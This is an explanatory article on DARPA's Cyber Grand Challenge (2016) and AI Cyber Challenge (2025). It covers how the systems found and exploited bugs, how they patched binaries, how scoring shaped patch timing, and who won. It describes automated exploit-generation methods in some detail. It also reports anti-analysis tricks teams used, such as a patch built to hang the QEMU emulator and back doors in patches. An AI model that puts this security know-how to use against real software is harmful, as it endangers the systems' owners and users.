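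The referee's values arrived only at run time, so Rex could not compute the input in advance. Instead, it packed a small constraint solver into each PoV, along with the conditions from the trace, and the PoV solved for the input once it received the values. This also worked for programs that required users to solve a puzzle. A program might print "Solve the equation: 6329*4291", with new numbers on each run, and continue only if it received the right answer, in this case 27157739. Rex detected that a condition on the input involved random data the program had already printed, and had the PoV read the numbers from the output before solving.

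Rex identified what the input controlled at the crash, matched the crash to one of a few types, and tried its techniques for that type until one worked. The types were an overwritten instruction pointer, an overwritten table of function pointers, and a read or a write at an address taken from the input. Rex did not have to identify the underlying programming mistake. Many different bugs cause the same type of crash, so these few types covered a good part of what Shellphish expected to encounter.

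PovFuzzer did the same job more simply, by changing one byte of the crashing input at a time and watching which registers changed. It was fast, but it failed if, for example, the program multiplied the input before using it. Team Shellphish admits that PovFuzzer was also a fallback in case angr had bugs.

A program can leak part of the flag page without crashing, for example by reading past the end of a buffer and printing what it finds. Colorguard looked for such leaks by tracing the program's execution on an input, treating the bytes of the flag page as unknowns and every other byte as fixed. If an unknown appeared in the output, Colorguard used the solver to check whether four consecutive flag bytes could be worked out from the output. Searching the output for flag bytes would have missed many leaks, because the challenge authors often disguised the bytes by combining them with other data.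 Colorguard was too slow to run on every input, so it traced only those the fuzzer had kept.

Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the final's 82 challenge sets, and the next best system exploited 11. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues blame errors in their code for some of the failures, but they also doubt that a "bag of techniques" can go much further. A person writing an exploit often first uses other features of the program to arrange its memory so that the bug has a useful effect. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash in which the memory was already arranged that way.

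Rex could take an intermediate step in one case, when a program crashed while reading from an address that the input controlled. Rex could then point the read at other data from the input and trace the program again to look for a more useful crash. This small search toward a goal is probably the closest the published design comes to planning an attack, though Shellphish had decided in advance when to try it and what would count as progress.

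Mechanical Phish also gained when people did some of the exploring. Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both DARPA's final and the human contest that followed at DEF CON, ran the system alongside its own members in the latter. The system used what the humans typed into the target programs as seeds. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input. They did not run the system without that input for comparison, but the result fits with the solver's failure on 28 of the 41 stuck programs. Getting deep into a program was often the hard part, and people could do it by using the program sensibly.

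### Mayhem's mix of methods

*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes an earlier version of Mayhem, a symbolic executor that supplied a working exploit with every bug it reported. It had to track many paths without running out of memory and handle memory accesses whose address depends on the input. For example, if a program looks up entry *i* in a table and *i* comes from the user, the result could be any entry. Mayhem popularised a compromise, later used by Driller, in which the engine can leave the address unknown when the program reads from memory but picks one value when the program writes. This makes the analysis feasible but can miss some solutions.

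The researchers also ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports 13,875 new bugs and 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line. Mayhem thus found far more bugs than it proved exploitable, with less than one exploit for every fifty bugs. Some of the other bugs may have been harmless, and some may have been too hard for Mayhem to exploit.

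ForAllSecure, the company Brumley co-founded, spent two years extending the system for the contest. One of its engineers recalls in the company's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* that much of the work went into the symbolic executor. Brumley writes that the team learned it had been wrong to look for the single best technique. The contest version combined symbolic execution with fuzzing and a search around known crashes, on the theory that bugs often occur near other bugs.

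Fuzzing triggered 67% of the bugs Mayhem found, and symbolic execution triggered the other 33%. Brumley says that the symbolic executor often reached a promising part of the program first and passed its input to the fuzzer, which then triggered the bug. The fuzzer's share therefore overstates what it could have found alone, much as in the Driller experiment.

Brumley also advised PPP, the human team that won at DEF CON, so he could compare people with the machine. PPP once suspected a particular line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of a combination of branches and program state too complicated for a person to follow. But Mayhem looked only for the kinds of vulnerability its programmers had specified, he says, while a person may notice that a program takes longer to reject a password that is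 nearly right and invent a new kind of attack from that.

### Patching a program without its source

The contest systems had to patch compiled binaries, so they could not insert a line of source code and recompile. Inserting an instruction into a binary moves everything after it, and other parts of the program may still refer to the old locations.

Patcherex had two ways around this. A detour overwrites an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere, which runs the added check and the displaced instruction and then jumps back. It is fairly reliable but makes the program bigger and slower. Reassembly converts the whole binary back into assembly language, edits it, and builds a new binary. The resulting program is faster than one patched with detours, but the tool has to work out which numbers in the program are addresses that must change when the code moves, and a wrong guess can break the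 program. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee correct guesses and would probably not do well on large, complex software. It suited DECREE programs because they were small, self-contained and mostly compiled without optimisation.

The changes can be generic or targeted. Generic hardening makes a whole class of bugs harder to exploit, wherever they are. Patcherex, for example, scrambled return addresses on the stack with a random number and unscrambled them just before use, so that an attacker who overwrote one couldn't choose where the program went. To save time, it skipped functions that seemed safe, including any called by more than five others, on the assumption that these were well-tested utilities. It also checked the destination of certain jumps and randomised the starting position of the stack.

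Another of its checks stopped a program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the flag page. This targeted what the referee counted as a leak but did not fix the underlying bug. A program that disguised the bytes before sending them, as many of the challenges did, would presumably get past the check.

A targeted fix changes the code where the bug is. It may barely slow the program, since it adds work in only one place, but the system must find the bug first. Mayhem both hardened the binary and, when it found a particular bug, added safety checks around the code responsible. Shellphish planned targeted fixes but didn't finish them, partly because it had too few people and partly because it feared replacing the same binary too often.

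Hardening a program without fixing its bugs was an effective defense under the rules of the final. A hardened program could still crash on a bad input, but the attacker scored nothing for the crash without also gaining control of the program or leaking data from it. The qualifier was stricter, since any crash counted against the defender. Outside the contest, a server's owner would still want to fix a bug that lets a stranger crash the server by sending a long name.

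Scoring allowed a patched binary to be up to 20% larger and to use up to 5% more time and 5% more memory without penalty. Team Shellphish says that hardening often could not stay under 5%, so it had Patcherex optimise the rest of the program to offset the slowdown, for instance by removing needless copies and keeping variables in registers. Because DARPA had left most binaries unoptimised, the patched versions often had no overall overhead. Patcherex made three versions of each binary: detoured, reassembled, and reassembled and optimised. The detoured version was the slowest but the least likely to be broken, while the optimised version was the fastest but the most likely to be broken.

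Mayhem tested its patches more thoroughly than Mechanical Phish did. It began generating regression tests as soon as it received a binary and replayed them on each patched version to check whether it still worked and how much slower it was. Mechanical Phish only checked that the patched binary did not crash on a few fixed strings, such as a single letter or a blank line. Its team, Shellphish, decided that thorough testing during the final was not worth the effort because its patches had almost never broken anything in rehearsals and its measurements of overhead differed from DARPA's by about 10%.

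Shellphish added some code to its patches to hinder rivals. One addition made QEMU, an emulator that many analysis tools depend on, hang forever while calculating a square root. The organisers' live display also used QEMU, and it froze during the final when they tried to show an attack on a binary containing this code.

### Xandra, the runner-up

TechX, the team behind Xandra, brought together the company GrammaTech and researchers from the University of Virginia, and its background was more in defence. Tran, a marketing specialist at GrammaTech, writes that Xandra used PEASOUP ("Preventing Exploits of Software of Unknown Provenance"), a technology the company first developed under a US Air Force contract. PEASOUP was meant to protect a binary of uncertain origin without waiting for somebody to find its bugs, which is close to what a defender had to do in the final.

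The results match that background. According to the abstract of *Xandra*, the team's own article, the system came first in security (preventing exploits), second in availability (keeping services working and efficient) and fourth in proving vulnerabilities in its rivals' services. It still finished ahead of Mechanical Phish, which had the most successful exploits of any system.

Team Shellphish claims that rivals exploited Mechanical Phish on fewer challenges than any other system, which seems to contradict Xandra's first place in security. Both could be true, because the security score counted the rounds in which a system was exploited, not the challenges. A system exploited on one challenge for forty rounds would score worse than one exploited on five challenges for two rounds each.

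## Why did the 2016 systems sometimes choose not to patch?

A patch in the 2016 final could be correct and still lose more points than it saved. In every round, each system earned a separate score for each active challenge set:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

*Availability* ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for how many functional tests the service passed and one for how much time, memory and disk space it used compared with the original. *Security* was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 otherwise. *Evaluation* rewarded attacks. It was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system exploited on that challenge set, so exploiting two of them gave 1.33.

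A system that left a service alone and attacked nobody therefore earned 200 points a round for that service, or 100 if a rival successfully attacked it. The maximum was 400. Price and colleagues multiplied the factors so that no team could win by excelling at only one, so a patch that broke a service reduced the service's score to zero, including any points for attacks, while a rival's successful attack only halved it.

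Team Shellphish gives the final scores, along with counts of successful attacks. The last column counts each service separately in each round.

| System | Final score | Challenge sets it exploited | Service-rounds in which rivals exploited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 160 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 68 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 87 |
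| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 104 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 189 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 127 |

Jima did worse than Crspy at both attack and defence, yet it finished about 10,000 points ahead. Crspy almost certainly lost those points on availability.

### What a patch cost

The largest penalty for patching was the round of downtime after each upload. Team Shellphish confirms that availability for the patched challenge set was zero during that round, and that the organisers ran no attacks on that set by or against the patching team. A system usually lost 200 points this way, and up to 400 if its own exploits were working against every rival. Price and colleagues intended the penalty to reflect how damaging downtime is in real networks and to stop teams from repeatedly replacing binaries. In interviews afterwards, some teams said it had led them to postpone patches or to patch each service only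 once.

A patched service could also lose points in every later round if the patch made it slower or increased its memory use. The first 5% of extra time or memory carried no penalty, but DARPA did not tell the teams how steeply the score would fall after that. Many of the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero. But DARPA had padded every binary with a PDF file and code to compute a checksum over it, and a system that removed these could offset some of the overhead of its defences.

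According to Team Shellphish, all but two teams avoided using the network filter because of the same worry about speed. Nobody could measure a filter's effect before the game, and during the game one service's filter slowed down other services.

Finally, rivals could study the patched binary for remaining flaws. This probably mattered less than the teams had feared, because few systems risked seriously analyzing a booby-trapped program.

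Attacks carried no comparable penalty. A system lost nothing by launching an exploit that failed, so its designers had little reason to hold exploits back, except that a rival might copy them from the network traffic.

### A worked example

Suppose a service has *n* rounds left, with a chance *p* in each that some rival will exploit it. Without a patch, the expected loss is 100*p* points a round. Patching loses 200 points once for the downtime. If the patch also reduces availability by 2%, it loses another 4 points a round.

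With 20 rounds left, the patch loses 200 + (20 × 4) = 280 points. Leaving the service alone loses, on average, 20 × 100*p* = 2,000*p* points, where *p* is the chance of an exploit in a given round. Patching is therefore better only if *p* is above 14%.

In general, patching with *n* rounds left is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 2/*n* + 0.04. The threshold is about 9% with 40 rounds left, 24% with ten and 44% with five. DARPA guaranteed that a challenge set would stay in play for at least ten rounds, and the average in the final was about 17.

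This calculation assumes that the patch stops every attack, that the system has no working exploit of its own for the service, and that *p* stays the same from round to round. The 2% is a loss of availability; a 2% slowdown would not have lowered the score. The calculation also ignores the points a rival gains from a successful attack. These were roughly 17 to 33 per round for each victim, and they mattered in a race for first place.

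The least realistic assumption is that *p* is constant. A rival with a working exploit will normally use it in every round, so *p* jumps from a small value to nearly 100%. A patch is then worthwhile even with only three rounds left. If the system can tell when an attack has succeeded, the best policy is therefore to wait for the first successful attack and then patch immediately.

Price and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the results. Competitors exploited only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, so most early patches protected services that nobody could attack. But Team Shellphish thought recognising an exploit was very difficult. The organisers reported when a service crashed, but a crash did not necessarily mean that an exploit had succeeded, and replaying captured traffic to check was unreliable.

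### Three systems, three rules

Mayhem's designers gave it the option to wait before patching. IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, an article by ForAllSecure's chief executive, David Brumley, describes "an expert system to decide when to patch", meaning a program that applies rules its designers have written. Brumley's earlier account of the contest explains that if the candidate patches for a program added more than about 5% overhead, it could be better to keep running the original, bug included, unless Mayhem had reason to think somebody was attacking the program. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only ten binaries in the whole game, although that number is low partly because Mayhem stalled.

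Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything. If it had an exploit ready in the second round after a challenge set appeared, it waited one round before patching so that the exploit could run against the other teams. Otherwise it uploaded its best available patch immediately. It then monitored the organisers' feedback, and if a service's performance fell below a set threshold, it restored the original binary and never patched that service again.

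Team Shellphish had considered three other policies: never patch, patch on detecting an exploit, and patch after launching an exploit of its own. The last assumed that if Mechanical Phish could exploit a program, a rival probably could too. The team says it chose to patch everything because it expected systems to exploit about 70% of the challenge sets, the share they had crashed in the qualifier. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, writing a year later, say the team decided a few hours before the start because it was confident that its patches worked well and added little overhead. Both reasons may have played a part, and both turned out to be wrong in the final. Mechanical Phish patched 78 challenge sets but had to withdraw ten patches because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In rehearsals, the combined failure rate had been under 2%.

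A timing error made this worse. One component sometimes treated a round as still open after it had ended, and uploaded a second, different patch while the service was still switching to the first. Mechanical Phish made 107 uploads in all. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points from downtime alone, more than twice its gap to second place.

Less is known about Xandra's rule for patching. Team Shellphish guesses from Xandra's low count of exploited service-rounds that it could detect when a rival was exploiting it and patched only then. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by a member of Xandra's team, credits good defence, good availability and an average offence that found exploits quickly, but doesn't give a patching rule.

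One of the three unnamed systems that Price and colleagues describe generally waited for signs of an attack before patching. After patching a service, it never replaced that service again, even when the feedback showed that the patch had reduced availability to zero. Its team later explained that it had removed, at the last minute, the code for handling such feedback.

### Whose strategy was it?

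People wrote all of the documented rules for when to withhold a patch. They decided what evidence the system would consider, how much overhead was acceptable and what would happen after a bad result. Nobody on the team had seen the programs, so the system used its own measurements to decide which services to leave unpatched.

A more goal-directed system could have changed its patching rule as the game went on. The round-by-round scores suggest that this might have helped, because exploitation became less common. In rounds 6 to 24, competitors exploited between four and seven of the 15 active challenge sets at any time. In rounds 38 and 39 they exploited none, and for the next 17 rounds they exploited one or two.

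Patching everything seems to have worked well at first. Compared with a system that did nothing, Mechanical Phish lost about 3,100 points in rounds 2 to 5, largely because many of its services were down, but gained about 5,200 over the next 11 rounds. It scored almost exactly 3,000 in each of those 11 rounds, as a system with 15 working, unexploited services would, which suggests that the patches were working. Attacks then became rarer, but Mechanical Phish kept patching. Its rule did not check whether the 70% estimate was right.

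In round 39, while nobody was exploiting anything, Mechanical Phish patched a program called NRFIN_00066, and the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. It applied its rollback rule to each service separately and restored the original binaries, which caused another round of downtime for every service. Over rounds 40 to 42 it earned about 4,900 points less than an idle system would have. Team Shellphish attributes the drop to a scoring fault that let one service's measurements affect the others'. Price and colleagues describe what is probably the same case and blame a service that was overusing the processor that all the services shared. Either way, a person who saw every service slow down at once would probably have suspected a shared cause, and might have withdrawn only the newest patch.

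Rubeus may have had similar trouble. Computerworld reported that it slowed down after issuing a patch. Its score fell to 744 in round 27, when doing nothing would have earned 2,800.

Mayhem's rule was more flexible because it took account of signs of attack, but its designers had specified the response in advance. There is no evidence that any of the systems invented a policy during the game or could have recognised that its policy was failing.

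### The system that did nothing

Soon after the final, an independent analyst used DARPA's published data to calculate what a system that never patched or attacked would have scored. For each challenge set in each round, the analyst gave this system 100 points if any competitor had exploited that challenge set against anyone, and 200 otherwise. Its total of 258,500 would have put it third, ahead of Mechanical Phish, and earned it $750,000.

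The analyst cautioned that he had reconstructed the scoring formula from incomplete descriptions and had not audited the official scores. He also could not rule out that some exploits had failed because every target was already patched. Those exploits would have worked against an idle system, so it might have scored lower than he estimated.

Team Shellphish did its own calculation, which made the harsher assumption that once any competitor had exploited a challenge set, the idle system would be exploited on it in every later round. The idle system still scored 255,678 points, just enough for third place. The team thought rivals were unlikely to have held back many exploits because of patches, since Mayhem had patched so little and would have been an easy target.

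The team also replayed the game with two other policies for Mechanical Phish, keeping its attacks.

| Policy | Mechanical Phish's score | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch everything (actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch only after launching its own exploit | 271,506 | 1st |

By this calculation, the team would have won $250,000 more if it had never patched, and $1,250,000 more with the best of the three policies. The replays also suggest that Mechanical Phish lost more points through its patching policy than it gained from its attacks, which were worth about 11,000 points (the difference between never patching and doing nothing at all).

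The claim that Mechanical Phish would have finished first is weaker than the rest, because the replay changes its score but not Mayhem's. If Mechanical Phish had delayed its patches, Mayhem could have exploited its unpatched services for longer and would have earned more. The winning margin in the replay is only 1,464 points, which Mayhem could have made up with about 45 to 90 more successful service-rounds against Mechanical Phish.

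Measurement error also matters. All systems started each challenge set with identical binaries, so their first-round availability scores should have been the same, but the averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points, with Mechanical Phish the lowest. Over a whole game, a difference of that size would come to about 4,000 points, more than the gap between third and fourth place. The team calls the exercise "all fantasy", since every competitor could name a decision it would have changed.

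### Mayhem's idle half

One real competitor, Mayhem, was inactive for most of the second half of the game, though accounts differ on when this began. IEEE Spectrum says that after round 40 the team could see that Mayhem had stopped submitting anything. The organisers refused a request to reboot it. Team Shellphish found that Mayhem's last successful attack came in round 49, and Computerworld describes it as disabled for most of the final 30 rounds. An exploit stayed in use until the system replaced it, so some of Mayhem's attacks may have continued after it stopped producing new exploits.

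The scores for the 46 rounds after its last successful attack make a useful comparison.

| System | Points from round 50 to the end |
| --- | --- |
| Xandra | 126,566 |
| Imaginary idle system | 125,300 |
| Mayhem | 125,028 |
| Mechanical Phish | 122,908 |

Mayhem earned almost exactly what the analyst's method predicts for a system that does nothing, and the two scores were identical in every round from 71 to 94. This makes the do-nothing result more believable, at least for the second half. An exploit that failed against everyone else's patches would probably have worked against Mayhem, which was idle, and the analyst's count would have included it. The first half had no idle target, so his second caveat still applies there.

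Mechanical Phish attacked and patched throughout these rounds but still scored about 2,100 points less than Mayhem. Xandra gained only about 1,500 points on Mayhem, which had led it by about 9,500. Mayhem won because of its first 50 rounds, in which it scored nearly 12,000 points more than an idle system would have.

### What an idle score measures

The analyst thought the game was sound, and an idle system's good result doesn't show that the rules were badly designed or that the competing systems achieved nothing. The idle system did well because its opponents could exploit so little, and it would have done badly against better attackers. Across the final, at least one competitor had a working exploit in about 18% of service-rounds. If that figure had been 70%, as Shellphish had expected, an idle system would have scored only about 185,000 points, and patching everything might have been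 the right choice.

Systems had a stronger reason to patch in the qualifier, where the organisers tested every submitted binary with the known proofs of its planted flaws and gave zero to any system that returned the original program. In the final, the organisers left all attacks to the competitors because they expected those proofs to stop working once teams began replacing binaries. A team therefore lost no points for a flaw that no competitor could exploit. Price and colleagues suggest that also using the organisers' proofs in the final might have given teams more reason to patch and shown more of what their systems could do.

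## What did the AI Cyber Challenge ask for, and who won?

In the 2016 final, a team lost no points for a flaw that no rival could exploit. DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), awarded points directly for patches. Its organisers tested patches against their own proofs of each planted flaw, and a working patch was worth three times as much as a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

The systems also worked on real C and Java source code instead of DECREE binaries, could query commercial language models, and had no opponents to attack.

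Rivals could still affect one another indirectly. The organisers tested every patch against the valid PoVs from all the systems, so a patch that stopped its own team's PoV might fail against a variant that another system had found. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's PoVs could thus lower a competitor's accuracy, which affected its score. But a system could not target a particular rival. Teams could also be disqualified for malicious patches, whereas in 2016 several teams had put back doors in theirs.

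### The semifinal

Forty-two teams entered the contest, and DARPA (2024) reports that nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal that August. They all worked on the same challenges, which the organisers had built from the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Apache Tika. Between them, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15, of which 11 were in C and four in Java. They found vulnerabilities in all five projects and patched at least one in each of four. They also found one real bug in SQLite. The seven highest-scoring teams received $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems.

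According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal exposed two mistakes in the competition's design. A patch earned points only if the same system had also proved the flaw with a PoV, which hurt systems that were better at repair than at discovery. Adapting to each project separately also took a lot of engineering. In the final, a patch could score without a PoV, and every project followed OSS-Fuzz conventions.

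### The final

The scored round followed three unscored practice rounds and was under way by 2 July 2025, when Trail of Bits published *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). The round lasted about 143 hours, in seven phases, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August.

The organisers scored 48 of the 53 challenge projects. These ranged from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. Sixteen were full scans and 32 were delta scans. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old bugs, because a published bug and its fix might have been in a language model's training data. Several challenges had no planted vulnerability, so the systems could not rely on there being a bug to find, as they could in 2016.

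In a delta scan, a vulnerability counted only if the code change had introduced or exposed it. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of faulty code that was already in the project but unreachable until the change altered a configuration setting.

Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, and a bug counted only if data passed to a harness could crash the program. Providing harnesses saved the systems much of the work a person does when starting to fuzz a new project. The other five challenges had no harnesses, and DARPA treated them as unscored research. Zhang and colleagues list "full autonomy" as a direction for future contests, meaning that systems would write harnesses and handle arbitrary build systems.

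Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing on Microsoft Azure and $50,000 for language models. If a team overspent either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards would count. Once the round opened, a system could reach only the contest's interface, the approved commercial models, and whatever it needed to build and run the harnesses. Teams could also use models they had trained themselves, as long as they ran them on Azure and published them.

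DARPA chose the targets, sent each task to the systems and set the format for every answer. The systems decided how to search, how to divide their money among tasks that arrived together, and when a result was good enough to submit.

### Four kinds of answer

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoV | An input that reliably crashes the program through a harness | 1 to 2 |
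| Patch | A change to the project's C or Java source code | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF verdict | A judgment that a warning is correct or incorrect, with a written reason | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A claim that earlier submissions concern the same vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

The weights reflect how much of a developer's time each answer would save or waste. A patch fixes the problem, while a PoV only shows that it exists. A correct bundle saves a developer from working out which reports belong together, but a wrong one can waste more time than no bundle, so it loses points.

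PoVs, patches and SARIF verdicts lost value with time. If *T* is the length of the task, which was 6 hours for a delta scan and 12 for a full scan, an answer submitted after *t* hours earned its maximum multiplied by

1 − *t* / (2*T*)

An answer earned full points if submitted immediately and half if submitted at the last minute. A bundle that linked a proof of vulnerability to a patch earned half their combined points, up to 4. Links to a SARIF report could raise the maximum to 7.

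Finally, the organisers multiplied the total for each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the fraction of the system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

Suppose a system receives a delta scan and submits a valid PoV after 1.5 hours. It earns 2 × (1 − 1.5/12) = 1.75 points. A correct patch at 3 hours earns 6 × (1 − 3/12) = 4.5. If the system correctly links the two, it earns another (1.75 + 4.5)/2 = 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

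If the PoV and the patch are both valid but concern different bugs, the link loses 3.125 points. The system then ends up with 3.125 points, half of what it would have earned without a link. Since a correct link gains as much as a wrong one loses, a system should link the two whenever the link is more likely to be right than wrong. It could also revise its bundles without penalty until the deadline. Most links were easy because the system had written the patch in response to the PoV it was linking. Zhang and colleagues count 91 correct bundles out of 99, and the patch was at fault in seven of the eight failures.

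The accuracy multiplier reduced the score only slightly for a few mistakes but sharply for many. PoVs that the organisers could not reproduce lowered *r*, as did failed or duplicate patches, but duplicate PoVs did not. If the system in the example had also submitted two failed patches, only two of its four submissions would have been accurate. At *r* = 50%, the multiplier would be 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, and the score would fall from 9.375 to about 8.79.

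That is a loss of less than 0.6 points. Spending another hour testing the good patch before submitting it would have lost the system 0.75 points, counting the effect on the bundle. So a system could guess a few times without losing much. But with ten failed patches, *r* falls to 17% and the system loses nearly half its points for the challenge.

### The scoreboard

Andrew Carney managed the contest for DARPA. His slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list each team's points before the accuracy multiplier and its final score. The difference is what the team lost through inaccurate submissions.

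| Team | System | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
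| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, the company that had narrowly missed the 2016 final, won $3 million. Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. Shellphish, which had built Mechanical Phish for the earlier contest, came fifth.

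Atlantis beat Buttercup by about 173 points. Patches account for 70 of these, bundles for 71, and PoVs for only 27. The bundle points partly follow from the others, since a bundle was worth half of what it linked. A system that could both prove and repair a bug therefore earned extra points for the combination. BugBuster earned the second-most points for PoVs but came sixth, because a fault in the code that submitted its patches made it lose most of its patch points.

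Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to the stability of their systems, since three of the seven largely stopped scoring partway through. The scores therefore don't rank the systems by technical ability.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) credits the winner, Atlantis, with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but the scoreboard shows 91% for Atlantis and 95% for Artiphishell.

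### How RoboDuck lost second place

Before the accuracy multiplier, RoboDuck had 227.0 points and Buttercup had 220.0. The multiplier reduced RoboDuck's score by 16.3 points and Buttercup's by 0.6, which put RoboDuck 8.7 points behind. If RoboDuck had avoided a little more than half of its penalty, Theori would have won another $1.5 million.

Overall, 44% of RoboDuck's submissions were correct, compared with 89% of Buttercup's. RoboDuck's patches were the main problem, with an accuracy of about 32%. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the bad submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suspect that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates. Trail of Bits (2025), writing before the contest data came out, also believed that accuracy had decided second place.

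Bursts of mistakes mattered because the organisers calculated accuracy separately for each challenge. FuzzingBrain's overall accuracy was 54%, higher than RoboDuck's, but it lost a larger share of its points, about 8% compared with 7%. A system that spread the same number of mistakes evenly over many successful challenges would have lost much less.

The penalties for Theori and FuzzingBrain both seem to have come from how their systems decided what to submit. Theori's system gave language models more freedom than any other team's, according to Zhang and colleagues, but that autonomy doesn't seem to explain its penalty, because FuzzingBrain had almost the same problem with a much simpler architecture.

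Many of these explanations come from people with a stake in the contest. Members of Team Atlanta did most of the work on Zhang and colleagues' study, and a gift from the team helped to pay for it. Its other authors include members of Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition. These connections gave the researchers the official database and access to all the teams, which outsiders would not have had. They also sent drafts to all seven finalists, three of whom confirmed the descriptions of their systems. The study openly reports Atlantis's failures, such as its silent breakdown on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. But its explanations of why Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped, which it calls hypotheses, concern Team Atlanta's closest competitors and rely on incomplete logs. The scores do not depend on these explanations,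 since Carney's slides give the same totals.

### How many bugs did they find?

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same results. In Carney's slides, the systems found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the total to 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose to 86% and 68%.

The corrected announcement still says, confusingly, that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43, which is 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities but about 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

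These totals count a bug if any of the seven systems found it. Buttercup, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. A user of one system should therefore not expect it to find 86% of a project's bugs, even if those bugs resemble the planted ones.

DARPA compares the final with the semifinal, where the systems found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities (22 of 59) and patched 25%. The average time to produce a patch also fell, from two hours to 45 minutes. The systems had clearly improved, but the targets and rules had also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in vulnerabilities found, from 37% to 86%, came from better systems. For example, the semifinal included the Linux kernel and did not reward a patch without a PoV. Zhang and colleagues also say the final tested coverage of real software more than exceptionally hard problems, which fits with how many of the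 bugs their ordinary fuzzer found.

The count of zero-days has changed too. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed theirs at about the same time. The systems had produced patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java, including three for which they had no PoV. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects, with 12 of the zero-days patched.

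Neither source explains the difference. The most likely reason is that DARPA's figure was an early one. According to Carney's slides, more information would follow once the organisers had finished reporting the bugs to maintainers. The later count came from people who had months with the contest database. The count also depends on when two crashes are treated as the same bug, which is often a matter of judgment. At least ten of the 15 Java zero-days involved a program running out of memory or stack space, and such crashes can be hard to tell apart. The figure of 25 is probably the better one to use, but neither number shows how serious the bugs were or what the maintainers did about them.

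### What cost $152?

DARPA says that teams spent about $152 "per competition task", and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities. A task does not appear to be a whole challenge project, because the seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, an average of nearly $1,000 per team for each of the 53 projects.

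Carney's slides define the figure more precisely as the cost of one success, where a success is a PoV, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle. A system that proved a bug, patched it and linked the two would have three successes. On that definition, $359,000 at $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes.

This is far more than the number of distinct results. For instance, the systems submitted only 91 correct bundles, and the organisers sent out only 13 SARIF reports for seven systems to judge. Duplicate PoVs, which carried no penalty, probably make up most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues report that Lacrosse, the least successful system in the final, produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory. If the calculation included those PoVs, they made the average cost per success look much lower.

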